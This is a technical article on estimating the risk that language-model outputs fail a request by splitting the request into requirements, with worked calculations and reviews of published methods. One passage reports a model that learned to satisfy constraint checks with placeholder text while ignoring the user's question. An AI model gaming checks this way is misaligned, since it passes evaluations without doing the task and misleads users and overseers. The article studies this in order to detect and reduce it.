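# Estimating uncertainty in language model outputs by splitting the task into requirements

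## Uncertainty about an answer and uncertainty about meeting a request

Uncertainty estimation for language models assigns an output a number that reflects how likely the output is to be wrong. A language model generates text by sampling one small piece at a time from a probability distribution, and the text is fluent whether or not it is correct. A good estimate helps people decide which outputs to accept and which to check. Researchers developed most of the methods on short factual questions, where an output is wrong if it differs from the correct answer.

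Much of what people ask of these models has no single correct answer. Take a request that will come back at every step of the method described below:

> Summarise the attached incident report for the company's board, in at most 120 words. Do not name any individual. Return JSON with the keys "summary" and "actions".

An output can fail this request in several unrelated ways. It can miss what mattered in the incident, run to 140 words, name the shift manager, or arrive as plain prose, which the receiving program rejects because it expects JSON (a text format of named fields that programs can read). Each condition that an output must meet is a requirement. The summary for the board is the goal, the word limit and the ban on names are constraints, and the JSON is the output format. A program can check the word limit and the JSON keys, which makes them hard requirements. Serving the board is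 a soft requirement because a person or another model has to judge it.

The method splits the request into requirements, estimates the chance that each is met, and combines the estimates into one measure of risk. This takes more work than computing a single score for the whole response, and whether it is worth doing depends on how the usual scores behave.

### How the usual scores work

*A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into four types: those that use the model's internal probabilities, compare repeated outputs, first group the outputs by meaning, or prompt the model for a confidence estimate.

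The internal probabilities come free with the text. For each token (a word or a piece of one) the model computes a probability given the request x and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole output s is the product of these, so the logarithms add up:

log P(s | x) = Σᵢ log P(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x)

Longer outputs get lower probabilities even when the model is equally sure of every token. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give an output probability of 0.35, and a hundred give about 0.00003. The common fix is to divide the sum of the tokens' log probabilities by the number of tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, though they concede that it has little theoretical justification. A worse problem is that token probabilities mix uncertainty about content with uncertainty about phrasing. For example, "Paris" and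 "It's Paris" are the same answer, but its probability is split between them.

Comparing repeated outputs is a way to estimate uncertainty without access to the model's probabilities. One sends the same request several times and gives each output a confidence based on how much it resembles the others. This assumes that correct outputs resemble the rest more than incorrect ones do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested this assumption statistically on eight datasets of question answering, summarisation and database queries, and found that it commonly holds. It fails when a model repeats the same mistake. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem as a misconception that all the samples share. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of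 Uncertainty in LLMs*, give an example in which Google's Gemma 3 model, asked a trivia question about Walter Matthau's first film, consistently gave the wrong answer, "The Gangster", instead of the reference answer, "The Kentuckian".

Semantic entropy applies the same idea to meanings. Farquhar and colleagues compute it in three steps:

1. Sample several outputs for the same request, ten in their main experiments.
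2. Put two outputs in the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question. A language model or a smaller classifier decides on entailment.
3. Add up the probabilities of the outputs in each cluster c to get P(c | x), rescale so that the clusters sum to one, and take the entropy:

SE(x) = − Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x), summed over the clusters c

Without token probabilities, P(c | x) can be estimated as the share of samples that fall in cluster c, which worked about as well in the paper's experiments. One example question is about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. If six of ten outputs give the correct protein variant and four give a different one, the entropy is 0.67 (with natural logarithms). The entropy is 0 if all ten outputs mean the same thing, and log 10, or 2.30, if they all differ in meaning.

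Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790 (0.5 is guessing), compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. The models date from 2023, and the tasks were short questions and school arithmetic. The method is meant to detect only arbitrary errors, the kind that change with the random seed, so it would miss the error in the film question above.

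Asking the model for its confidence is the simplest approach, but its results are uneven. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the probabilities that people attach to 115 expressions such as "likely" and "possible", then used them to convert models' hedges into probabilities. The resulting estimates beat guessing in seven of eight pairings of model and dataset, but were worse than guessing for GPT-4o on school mathematics. Models often used "possible" when their confidence was much higher than that of a person using the word, so their hedges can't be read in the same way as a person's.

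### Measuring whether a score is any good

A risk score should be calibrated and should rank outputs correctly, but it can do either without the other. A score is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about a fifth of the outputs given a 20% risk of failure should fail. It ranks outputs correctly when failures get higher risk scores than successes, whatever the exact values are.

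Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Outputs are grouped into bins by stated risk, and ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean stated risk and its failure rate, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin. AUROC measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. The Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between the stated risk and the outcome (1 for failure, 0 for success), so lower is better.

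Suppose a scorer assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to five outputs, one of which fails, and 0.4 to five others, three of which fail. The observed failure rates are 0.2 and 0.6, so the gaps between risk and failure rate are 0.1 and 0.2. The two groups are the same size, so the ECE is the plain average of the gaps, 0.15. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each output's risk and its outcome (1 for failure, 0 for success), which is 2.25 / 10, or 0.225. The four failures and six successes form 24 pairs. The failure has the higher risk in 12 pairs and the same risk in 10. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

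We can replace 0.1 with 0.2 and 0.4 with 0.6, the observed failure rates. We could also drop the scorer and state a risk of 0.4 every time, since four of the ten failed.

| Stated risks | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 for every output | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated on these ten outputs, but it is useless for choosing which of them to check because it is the same for all of them. Correcting the numbers in the second row removed the calibration error without changing the ranking. The difference between calibration and ranking matters especially for semantic entropy, because a value such as 2.30 is not a probability. We can rank outputs by their entropy directly, but we have to map it to failure frequencies before using it in a calculation with probabilities.

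### Why a whole-response score misleads on instructions

Ask a model for one sentence on the benefits of exercise. One output reads "Regular exercise strengthens the heart", another "People who exercise tend to sleep better". Both do what the instruction asked, yet neither entails the other, so they land in separate clusters. Ten samples naming ten different benefits would give the highest semantic entropy that ten samples can give, with no failure among them. (The exercise example comes from Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?*.)

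In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse uncertainty scores perform when a question has several valid answers. They wrote 539 questions in matched versions, one with a single right answer and another that accepted any one of several, such as naming an animal that lives in the desert. They computed 16 uncertainty scores for five models' answers and evaluated each score by its prediction–rejection ratio, which is 1 if rejecting the most uncertain answers first works as well as possible and 0 if it works no better than rejecting at random. Every score did worse when several answers were valid. The ratio for semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.429, and the ratio for stated confidence fell furthest, from 0.611 to 0.262.

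Uncertainty scores based on token probabilities increase with the number of good answers. If N outputs are equally good and the model spreads its probability evenly over them, each one gets probability 1/N, and the uncertainty score is log N. Methods that compare samples have the same problem, since a model that can give many good answers will give different ones.

These were factual questions, and the models did not include the newer kind that reason at length before answering, so the drop may not be the same size for instructions. The same mechanism very likely applies, though, and its effect is probably stronger. A quiz question may have a handful of valid answers, but *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even a precisely specified request, such as one for a poem on a given topic, can have infinitely many. A 120-word summary of an incident report also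 has too many acceptable versions to list.

The opposite error is also possible. If the instruction had asked for a sentence of at most ten words and the model returned the same fourteen-word sentence every time, semantic entropy would be zero even though every output failed. Clustering by meaning is designed to ignore differences in wording and length, which are what constraints and output formats regulate. For example, a summary in valid JSON means the same thing as that summary in plain prose, but a program that expects JSON can use only the first.

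Missing information in the request also lowers the uncertainty scores, when it should raise them. In a third version of their questions, Goloburda and colleagues removed a detail that the answer depended on. The models mostly picked one reading and answered with apparent confidence, and the uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

### Three things that go by the name of decomposition

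Several research groups have concluded that one number is not enough to describe uncertainty and have proposed decomposing it, but they do not all mean the same operation by "decomposing".

One kind of decomposition separates uncertainty by source, traditionally into uncertainty in the data, such as a vague prompt, and uncertainty in the model, which better training could reduce. Taparia and colleagues use three sources, and estimate each by varying one thing while holding the rest fixed. They vary the prompt (five paraphrases), the model (five separately fine-tuned copies) or only the sampling (five runs of one prompt on one model), and compute semantic entropy for each set of answers. On trivia questions, the paraphrases predicted the errors of the larger Gemma model best (AUROC 0.761, against 0.636 for repeated sampling), while repeated sampling was slightly better for the smaller Llama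 3 model. On school mathematics, none of the estimates reached 0.6. The labelling may partly explain these low scores, because the researchers counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference, which is a crude test for arithmetic. They also warn that their three estimates do not add up to the total uncertainty. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, derive terms that do add up to the total, including a separate one for what the user left unsaid.

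Knowing the source of the uncertainty helps in choosing a remedy, for example asking a clarifying question when the prompt is vague or searching documents when the model lacks knowledge. But it is not enough to tell whether the draft meets a specific requirement, such as naming the shift manager.

Another kind of decomposition splits the output into factual claims. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 claims from 21 short biographies written by GPT-4. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, sampled three new answers to each question, and averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. This average identified false claims better than asking the model directly whether the claim was likely to be true. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a simpler method, which samples 25 new outputs, classifies each as supporting, contradicting or not bearing on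 the claim, and computes the entropy of those three shares.

The claims in an output don't cover what it leaves out. Every claim in a board summary could be true even though the summary omits that the plant is still shut and names the engineer on duty.

The remaining kind of decomposition splits the request. *Rubricon* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model list the "atomic" requirements of a task, one obligation per item, with format requirements in a separate group. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) has a model separate the main objective from the constraints and then sort the constraints into hard and soft. Both prompts produce lists without probabilities, but of the three kinds of decomposition, only a list of requirements directly addresses whether an output did what the user asked. The other two can still help with individual requirements. For example, if the summary must be faithful to the report,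 scoring its claims one by one is a sensible way to estimate whether it meets that requirement.

### Before and after the output exists

The question "How likely is the output to meet the 120-word limit?" has two meanings, depending on when someone asks it. Here x is the request, y is an output and j is one of the requirements.

- Before generation: qⱼ(x), the chance that an output the model is about to produce for x will meet requirement j.
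- After generation: pⱼ(x, y), the chance that this particular output y has met it.

Both are satisfaction probabilities, and averaging the second over all the outputs the model might produce gives the first:

qⱼ(x) = Σ P(y | x) pⱼ(x, y), summed over the possible outputs y

Suppose the model writes twenty drafts of the board summary and sixteen stay within the word limit. Before the next draft is written, its estimated chance of meeting the limit is 0.8. If that draft has 131 words, which is over the limit, its chance is now zero, and it would be wrong to report 0.8 for it. In general, a program can check a hard requirement once the output exists, which removes the uncertainty. Soft requirements remain somewhat uncertain after generation because the person or model judging the output can make mistakes.

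Before generation, the chance that an output will meet a request depends on things that don't affect checking it afterwards, such as phrasing. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compares several phrasings of instructions that ask for an exact count. One phrasing with "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 percentage points compared with a plain positive instruction. Keeping the instruction positive but moving the target count to a later position lowered it by 18.2 points. Checking the count is equally easy in every case. An estimate made before generation therefore applies to one wording of the request and may not hold if the prompt is rewritten.

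The usual scores also differ in whether they describe the request or a particular answer. Semantic entropy describes the request, since it measures the spread of possible outputs and has the same value whichever one the user receives. Farquhar and colleagues describe two older methods, one of each kind. P(IK), short for "I know", predicts from the question whether the model would answer correctly. P(True) takes an existing answer and uses the probability that the model assigns to "True" when asked about it. For the board summary, the chance before generation helps decide whether to use this model and this wording, while the chance after generation determines whether a given draft goes out.

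### The four steps

The method then runs as follows for the board summary.

First, split the request into requirements. A missed requirement never gets a score, and an invented one raises false alarms.

The second step is to estimate a satisfaction probability for each requirement. A word counter and a JSON parser can check the hard requirements. The soft ones need a person, repeated sampling or a judge model, which is a language model that assesses whether an output meets a requirement. The component risk is one minus the satisfaction probability.

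The third step is to combine the component risks into an overall risk. This can be the probability that at least one requirement fails, or an expected loss in which naming an employee counts as a greater loss than exceeding the word limit by five words. The two measures can rank the same drafts differently. Both must account for failures that occur together. For example, a draft that retells the incident at length is more likely both to exceed the word limit and to name an employee.

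The fourth step is to calibrate the stated component risks and the overall risk by comparing them with how often outputs failed and correcting them. Both need calibrating, because well-calibrated component risks still give a wrong total if the rule that combines them is wrong.

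## Splitting a request into requirements

Every later step uses the list of requirements, so an error in the list affects the overall risk. In the published schemes, a language model writes the list from the user's request and a prompt that defines the parts to look for, often with a few example splits. It returns the parts as labelled or numbered text. The schemes differ in which parts they extract and in whether the list includes the goal.

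### What the splitting model returns

Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, worked with requests that real users had typed into AI assistants. They gave GPT-4 one request at a time, along with five worked examples, and had it return three parts:

- the task, which is the main thing the user wants;
- the context, which is any background or source text that the task needs, such as a paper to summarise;
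- the constraints, a numbered list of conditions on length, format, content, style and so on.

In one worked example, a user wants a 150-word paragraph on epidermolysis bullosa, a genetic skin disease. The task is to write a paragraph about the disease, and the context is empty. The rest of the request becomes five constraints: describe the clinical features, summarise the common genetic causes, explain the inheritance pattern, use simple language, and keep to about 150 words.

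GPT-4 split requests more reliably when it had a separate place for the context, even though the researchers merged the context back into the task afterwards. This may be because a model with no place for quoted material could easily mistake a question in that material for one that the output has to answer. Another of their example requests opens with a pasted email that asks a client "What are your current needs?", and the user wants a follow-up to that email.

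*IFDECORATOR* uses almost the same three parts (task description, constraints and input) but forbids repeating content between them. With a second prompt, the model goes through the constraints one at a time, describing how someone could verify each one, then labeling it hard if a program could do this and soft otherwise. A third prompt turns each soft constraint into a checklist of yes/no questions for a judge model.

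If the model labels "keep it brief" as hard, someone has to invent a word limit the user never gave. Soft requirements are probably the majority. Only 6.3% of the constraints Ferraz and colleagues found in real requests belonged to one of the 25 types in IFEval, a popular benchmark whose constraints a program can check. Programs can check some other types, so the share of hard requirements is higher than 6.3%. But the most common specific type was an instruction to include particular content, which often needs a judge to check.

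Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *XIFBench*, skip the separate parts and have GPT-4o write a single list of yes/no questions. XIFBench is a benchmark of instruction following in six languages. Each question has to come from the explicit wording of the instruction, without any inference, and has to cover one indivisible aspect. One example instruction asks for an explanation of Fermat's Last Theorem, set in an interview with a mathematician, laid out as a list of frequently asked questions, and concise, with at most three sentences. It becomes five questions:

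1. Does the response explain the theorem?
2. Is the explanation set in such an interview?
3. Does it use the question-and-answer layout?
4. Is it concise?
5. Does it stay within three sentences?

A more recent scheme, from *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026), treats the form of the answer as a separate source of failure. It labels benchmark questions by the information the model has to work from, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it, and the output constraint. The output constraint covers the required form of the answer, such as an option letter, a number in the right units or code that runs.

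They show why this matters with a model whose score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by almost half to 25.14 after further training. The model often gave the correct answer and then kept writing, which made it seem worse at reasoning. The training setup had left out the signal that teaches a model when to stop. Restoring that signal raised the score to 66.44, above its level before the extra training, without changing the training data.

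This scheme describes test questions, so applying it to users' requests is an inference. Scoring content and form separately is still useful for requests, because under a single score a good summary in broken JSON looks the same as a bad summary. But the solving operation doesn't belong on a list of requirements, since someone who wants a summary rarely cares how the model produces it.

### The goal needs its own score

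XIFBench includes the goal of the request in its list of requirements. For a request to explain Fermat's Last Theorem, the first question is whether the response explains it. Ferraz and colleagues score only the constraints, so under their method an output could in principle get full marks without doing the task.

A response can satisfy the constraints in a request without achieving the user's goal. *IFDECORATOR* includes cases of this. In one, the user asks which British Basketball League team plays in Plymouth and wants at least two placeholders in square brackets. The model returned a few broken sentences full of placeholders, which satisfied the constraint, but never named the team. This model had an unusually strong incentive to exploit the checks because training had rewarded it for passing them. But a list of requirements that omits the goal would miss the same failure in any model.

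To reduce these shortcuts, the researchers added a separate check of whether the response serves the instruction's purpose. They measured its effect with trap instructions designed to elicit such shortcuts. A model trained without the check took the shortcut on 14.53% of the trap instructions, and a model trained with the check did so on 7.60%.

### The board summary as four requirements

Here is one way to split the request for the board summary:

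| Requirement | Kind | Question about the output |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | soft | Does it give the board an accurate account of what mattered in the incident? |
| Word limit | hard | Is the summary at most 120 words long? |
| Ban on names | soft | Does it avoid naming any individual? |
| Output format | hard | Is it valid JSON with the keys "summary" and "actions"? |

The table combines the audience with the goal because a judge can't decide whether the summary covers what mattered without knowing who will read it. A board needs to know whether the plant is still shut, while a maintenance team needs to know which valve failed. Ferraz and colleagues list the target audience as a type of constraint, so their scheme would probably make "for the company's board" a fifth item. That works well when the audience affects only the style. The drawback of combining them is that a low score for the goal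 could mean either that the summary left something out or that it was too technical.

The user never asked for accuracy, so the word "accurate" is an addition. Without it, no requirement would rule out a summary that invents an injury, which the user clearly wouldn't want.

The word limit is a hard requirement only after someone decides which words count. In the table, it applies to the "summary" field but not to "actions", though the user may have meant it to cover both.

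The ban on names is listed as soft in the table because a program can't fully check it. A program with a list of everyone in the report would catch most violations, but it would miss a misspelled name. It also couldn't determine whether "the shift manager on duty that night" breaks the rule, since the phrase contains no name but everyone at the plant knows who it refers to.

The output format could be split into three requirements: the text parses as JSON, it has the first key, and it has the second. A single requirement is enough, because the receiving program rejects the output if any of these conditions fails. An output with an empty "actions" field would pass the format check even though the key implies some content, so whoever judges the goal has to look at that field too.

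### How often automatic splits need correcting

Ferraz and colleagues reviewed GPT-4's splits of 302 requests by hand and corrected or rewrote 42.4% of them. Their guidelines allowed changes only when a split's faults would affect how outputs were judged, so most of the changes were probably not cosmetic.

The figures for XIFBench look much better. Li and colleagues had two annotators check GPT-4o's lists of questions for 60 instructions. They found that 99.8% of the questions came from the explicit wording of the instruction and 95.9% covered a single aspect. The lists were complete for 56 of the 60 instructions (93.3%).

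Part of the gap comes from what the two studies counted. Ferraz and colleagues counted whole splits with any fault worth correcting, while the 95.9% is a share of individual questions. If faults occur independently, about 19% of five-question lists would contain at least one compound question (1 − 0.959⁵).

The instructions were also easier to split than what people actually type, because GPT-4o had written most of them by combining a simple instruction with one to five separate constraints, and annotators had removed the unclear ones. The test of completeness was also narrow. A list counted as complete if it covered everything explicit, so leaving out implicit requirements, as the rule against inference requires, didn't count as a fault.

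Neither study compared the model's list with one that a person had written independently. The reviewers saw the model's list first, and it is easier to approve a plausible list than to notice what it lacks, so both figures may understate how many requirements the models missed. The models date from 2023 and 2024, though, and current ones probably split requests better.

### How a split goes wrong

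Missing a requirement makes the estimate of overall risk too low, even if the other scores are well calibrated. If the model leaves the ban on names off the list, a draft that names the shift manager can still meet every listed requirement. Omitting an implicit requirement, such as accuracy, has the same effect.

Letting the model infer requirements fixes some of these omissions, but the model also invents requirements. The guidelines for XIFBench give the example of a user who asks what colour goes best with teal. The user didn't ask for an explanation, so a question about whether the response explains its choice would wrongly fail a response that only names a suitable colour. For the board summary, a model might infer that the output must state the cause of the incident, which is impossible if the investigation is still under way. A sensible compromise is to allow inferred requirements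 but label them, so that a person can delete the wrong ones. A fixed checklist for all summaries would also catch some omissions, but some of its items wouldn't fit every request.

When a requirement combines two conditions, its satisfaction probability doesn't show which one may have failed. Li and colleagues give the example "Maintain a neutral but informative tone". If its probability is 0.5, the output may be certainly neutral with an even chance of being informative, or the other way round, and the two cases need different corrections. Even the worked examples in a prompt can contain compound requirements. One example that Ferraz and colleagues gave GPT-4 splits a request for a blog post answering eleven questions about toasters into only eight constraints, one of which covers both how long a toaster lasts and how often to replace it.

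Splitting a request too finely creates duplicate requirements. The XIFBench guidelines endorse splitting "short, concise summary" into one question about whether the summary is short and another about whether it is concise. A summary that fails one will nearly always fail the other, so the same failure counts twice in the total.

The goal and the constraints can also duplicate each other. Ferraz and colleagues allow the same information to appear in the task and in a constraint, which does no harm in their scheme because they never score the task. But scoring the goal as well would count the repeated information twice. The rule in *IFDECORATOR* against repeating content between parts is therefore better for estimating risk.

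A conditional requirement may not apply. Suppose that the user had added "If anyone was injured, say so in the first sentence". A yes/no question has no answer for a report without injuries, and a judge that answers "yes" in those cases makes the requirement look easier than it is. We can record the condition separately and calculate

component risk = P(condition holds) × (1 − P(requirement met | condition holds))

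An instruction may apply only to incident reports that mention an injury. If 30% of reports mention one and the model follows the instruction in 80% of those cases, the risk of failing this requirement is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06, for a report that nobody has read yet. For a report known to mention an injury, the risk is 0.2, more than three times as high. Readers can't see this difference if the record shows only "met in 94% of cases".

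Requirements about each item in an output have a similar problem. One request in the dataset of Ferraz and colleagues asks for three recommended dishes for each restaurant. An output that lists no restaurants meets this requirement, so the list of requirements also needs one that the output include restaurants. About 6% of the constraints in their dataset were of this kind.

Some users state wishes instead of requirements. In another worked example, a user who wants a rap about AI says it "would be cool" to have a catchy chorus. The split turns this into the constraint that the song "may have" one. No output can fail that constraint, so it adds nothing to the risk estimate. It would be better to mark the chorus as a preference with a low weight.

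### How finely to split

XIFBench and DeCRIM use different rules for when to stop splitting a request. XIFBench splits it into the smallest questions that a judge can still answer independently. DeCRIM breaks up a constraint when it combines unrelated conditions, and otherwise relies on common sense about how people would write the constraint.

Splitting a request more finely shows more precisely what went wrong. It can also turn part of a soft requirement into a hard one. For example, "a readable summary of at most 120 words" needs a judge as a single requirement, but if we separate the word limit, a program can check that part with certainty.

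Judges also seem to be more accurate when they are asked about each requirement separately. Ferraz and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo check 982 constraints, either all the constraints of a request at once or one at a time, with written reasoning in both cases. They scored how well it detected unmet constraints, where 100 means it flagged all of them and nothing else. Judging constraints one at a time raised the score from 48.5 to 65.5 and the cost from $4.10 to $8.30. The constraints were the same in both conditions, so the experiment supports judging requirements separately but doesn't show that a longer list would be better.

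A longer list also gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 5% of the requirements that an output meets, and that these errors are independent. With four requirements, the chance of at least one false alarm on a perfect output is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. With twelve, the chance is 46%.

Small requirements can also lose their meaning when separated from the rest of the request. Ferraz and colleagues require every constraint to be understandable on its own, because the judge reads them one at a time. "Apply the same limit to the actions" would not meet this requirement, so the model would have to rewrite it to include the actual number.

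When estimating risk, a requirement is worth splitting if its parts can fail separately and someone would respond differently to each failure. The goal and the word limit pass this test because a summary that misses the point needs rewriting, while one of 131 words only needs trimming. "Short" and "concise" don't pass, and neither do the three JSON checks.

### Using the list to correct outputs

Ferraz and colleagues also tested whether a list of constraints helps a model correct its own outputs. Their method, DeCRIM (short for "decompose, critique and refine"), has four steps:

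1. The model answers the request.
2. A model lists the constraints.
3. A critic, which is another name for a judge model, checks the answer against each constraint and reports the unmet ones.
4. The first model revises its answer using the report.

The last two steps repeat until the critic finds nothing wrong or the process reaches ten rounds.

Mistral 7B, a small open model, wrote and revised the answers. The researchers tested it on the 302 real requests and on the 541 artificial instructions in IFEval. The baseline was a single answer to a prompt that reminded the model to follow all the constraints. The researchers varied the critic and the source of the list. The reference lists came with the two datasets, and people had verified them. The fine-tuned critic was a copy of Mistral that the researchers had trained to imitate GPT-4-Turbo's judgements. The table gives the percentage of requests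 for which the answer met every constraint.

| List of constraints | Critic | Real requests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | None | 76.8 | 60.1 |
| Mistral's own | Mistral | 75.2 | 60.1 |
| Mistral's own | Fine-tuned Mistral | 80.5 | 60.8 |
| Reference | Mistral | 78.5 | 62.3 |
| Reference | Fine-tuned Mistral | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| Reference | Strongest available | 93.7 | 80.4 |

When Mistral did everything itself, the list didn't help. A better list helped with either critic. With the fine-tuned critic, replacing Mistral's own list with the reference list added 1.9 points on the real requests and 4.1 on IFEval. Improving the critic could add much more. With the reference list, replacing Mistral with the strongest critic added 15.2 points on the real requests and 18.1 on IFEval.

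The gains on the real requests are probably overstated. GPT-4-Turbo was both the strongest critic and the judge of the final answers, so the 93.7% partly measures how well Mistral can satisfy GPT-4-Turbo. The fine-tuned critic had also learned from GPT-4-Turbo. On IFEval, where a program scores the answers, the fine-tuned critic with Mistral's own list gained only 0.7 points. The results also come from whichever round turned out best, which a user wouldn't know in advance.

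The critic judged each constraint only as met or unmet, so the experiments tested whether a list helps to correct outputs, not whether it helps to estimate their risk. But they suggest that a good list is of limited use if the judgements about its items are poor.

Another model also compared the overall quality of the answers before and after revision. With Mistral's own list and the fine-tuned critic, it chose the revised answer in 37.1% of the revised cases on the real requests and the original in 22.0%, and found no difference in the rest. On IFEval it chose the original more often, in 29.5% of cases compared with 17.1% for the revised answer, even though slightly more answers met all their constraints after revision.

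## Estimating the chance that each requirement is met

The board summary has four requirements, and each one needs an estimate of the probability that it is met. Five estimators are in common use. Some give the probability for a request before anything is written, and others give it for one finished output.

| Estimator | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Program check | one output | met or not met |
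| Pass rate | many outputs for the same request, and a way to check them | share of outputs that pass |
| Judge's yes/no probability | the request, one output and one requirement | probability that the judge answers "yes" |
| Stated confidence | the same | a number that the model writes |
| Probe | a model's internal activations, and labelled examples | probability from a small classifier |

### Checking a finished output with a program

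A program check applies a fixed rule to the text and returns 1 or 0. For the word limit, it counts the words in the "summary" field and compares the count with 120. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), a paper on training models to follow instructions, checks length and format with rules or code, and style and coherence with a judge model. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the checks in the same way, partly because language models count badly.

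A program that checks a requirement can give the wrong result because the rule it applies may differ from what the request needs. For example, a strict parser rejects JSON with a line of greeting in front of it, though the receiving program might skip that line. Using the receiving program's own parser for the check avoids this problem.

Some checks settle only one of the two answers. If a program finds a name from the staff list in the summary, the summary almost certainly breaks the ban on names. If it finds none, the summary may still break the ban, and estimating that chance takes another method.

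### Counting passes over repeated samples

The pass rate is the simplest estimate of the chance that a draft not yet written will meet a requirement. It is k/n, where n is the number of outputs sampled for the request and k is the number that meet the requirement when checked. The same samples can be checked against every requirement, so a longer list needs more checks but no extra drafts.

The main weakness is noise. In the earlier example, sixteen of twenty drafts stayed within the word limit, for a pass rate of 0.8. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.94, so the model might comply only a little more than half the time or nearly always.

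A perfect record is even easier to misread. Suppose ten drafts out of ten pass. If the true failure rate is f and the drafts are independent, the chance of ten passes is (1 − f)¹⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − f)¹⁰ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten clean drafts are therefore compatible with a requirement that fails a quarter of the time. The bound shrinks slowly as the number of drafts grows:

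| Drafts, all passing | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If all n sampled outputs meet a requirement, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n for large n. Zhao and colleagues sample 11 outputs to estimate how well a model satisfies each constraint in an instruction. This is enough to find constraints that fail often, but even if all 11 outputs satisfy a constraint, the upper bound on its failure rate is still 24%.

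A pass rate of 1 also gives a component risk of exactly zero, which ten drafts are too few to justify. One remedy is to add one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure, so that k passes in n drafts give an estimated pass rate of (k + 1)/(n + 2). Ten passes in ten drafts then give 11/12, or a risk of about 8%. This assumes beforehand that every failure rate is equally likely, which is too pessimistic for a requirement such as valid JSON if the software already forces the model to write JSON.

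The drafts must come from the same model, prompt wording and settings that will produce the real output. The sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, matters most. At temperature zero the model writes nearly the same draft every time, so twenty drafts give little more information than one.

We should use the pass rate instead of the spread between samples, because a model that reliably breaks a requirement has little spread. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) converts each output into a form that suits the task, such as a set of answers, and measures the spread there instead of in the wording. On question answering, summarisation and translation, this tracked the quality of outputs better than existing scores did. The paper didn't test requirements, but we could convert each draft into a row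 of "met" and "not met" marks. For a requirement with pass rate p, the paper's formula for sets would then give an uncertainty of min(p, 1 − p). At a pass rate of 0.8, this uncertainty and the component risk are both 0.2. At a pass rate of 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.1, although the component risk is 0.9.

### Bounding the pass probability with BEAVER

Sampling never shows what the model would do in the cases it didn't draw. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's response satisfies a formal condition. Their method searches the tree of possible outputs:

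1. Run the model on the request to get the probability of every possible first token.
2. Pick the most probable unfinished beginning and run the model again to get the probabilities of its continuations.
3. When a beginning reaches the marker that ends the output, check the complete output with the program.
4. Stop when every unfinished beginning has a probability below a chosen tolerance, or when the budget runs out.

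At any point in the search, the bounds are

lower bound = total probability of the complete outputs that pass

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the complete outputs that fail

Suppose a form asks for the severity of the incident in one word: low, medium or high. The first run of the model gives "high" a probability of 0.60, "medium" 0.25, "The" 0.10 and everything else 0.05. A second run gives a 95% chance that the output ends after "high", so the chance of meeting the format is at least 0.57. A third gives a 96% chance that it ends after "medium", which raises the lower bound by 0.24 to 0.81. An output that starts with "The" can't comply, so the upper bound is 0.90. The range of 0.81 to 0.90 has no sampling error because it is calculated from the model's probabilities rather than estimated from sampled outputs.

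The researchers tested five open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text, using 300 prompts for each task. They called a prompt risky if the chance of an acceptable response was below 0.9. On toxic text, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a baseline that samples outputs, and needed less than a quarter as many model runs.

That comparison doesn't show that BEAVER works better than an ordinary pass rate. The baseline also had to give guaranteed bounds, so it added up the probabilities of the distinct outputs it sampled, and repeats added no information. Its budget of 2,500 model runs is enough for at least 78 complete responses of up to 32 tokens each. If 30% of those passed, a confidence interval would lie far below 0.9, and the prompt would count as risky without any search. BEAVER removes the small chance that the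 confidence interval is wrong.

BEAVER has four main limits:

- It needs the model's probabilities for the next token at every step, so it works on open models or inside the company that owns the model.
- The guarantee holds only at temperature 1.
- The check must always give the same verdict on the same output. A judge model can qualify, but the bounds then describe what the judge would accept.
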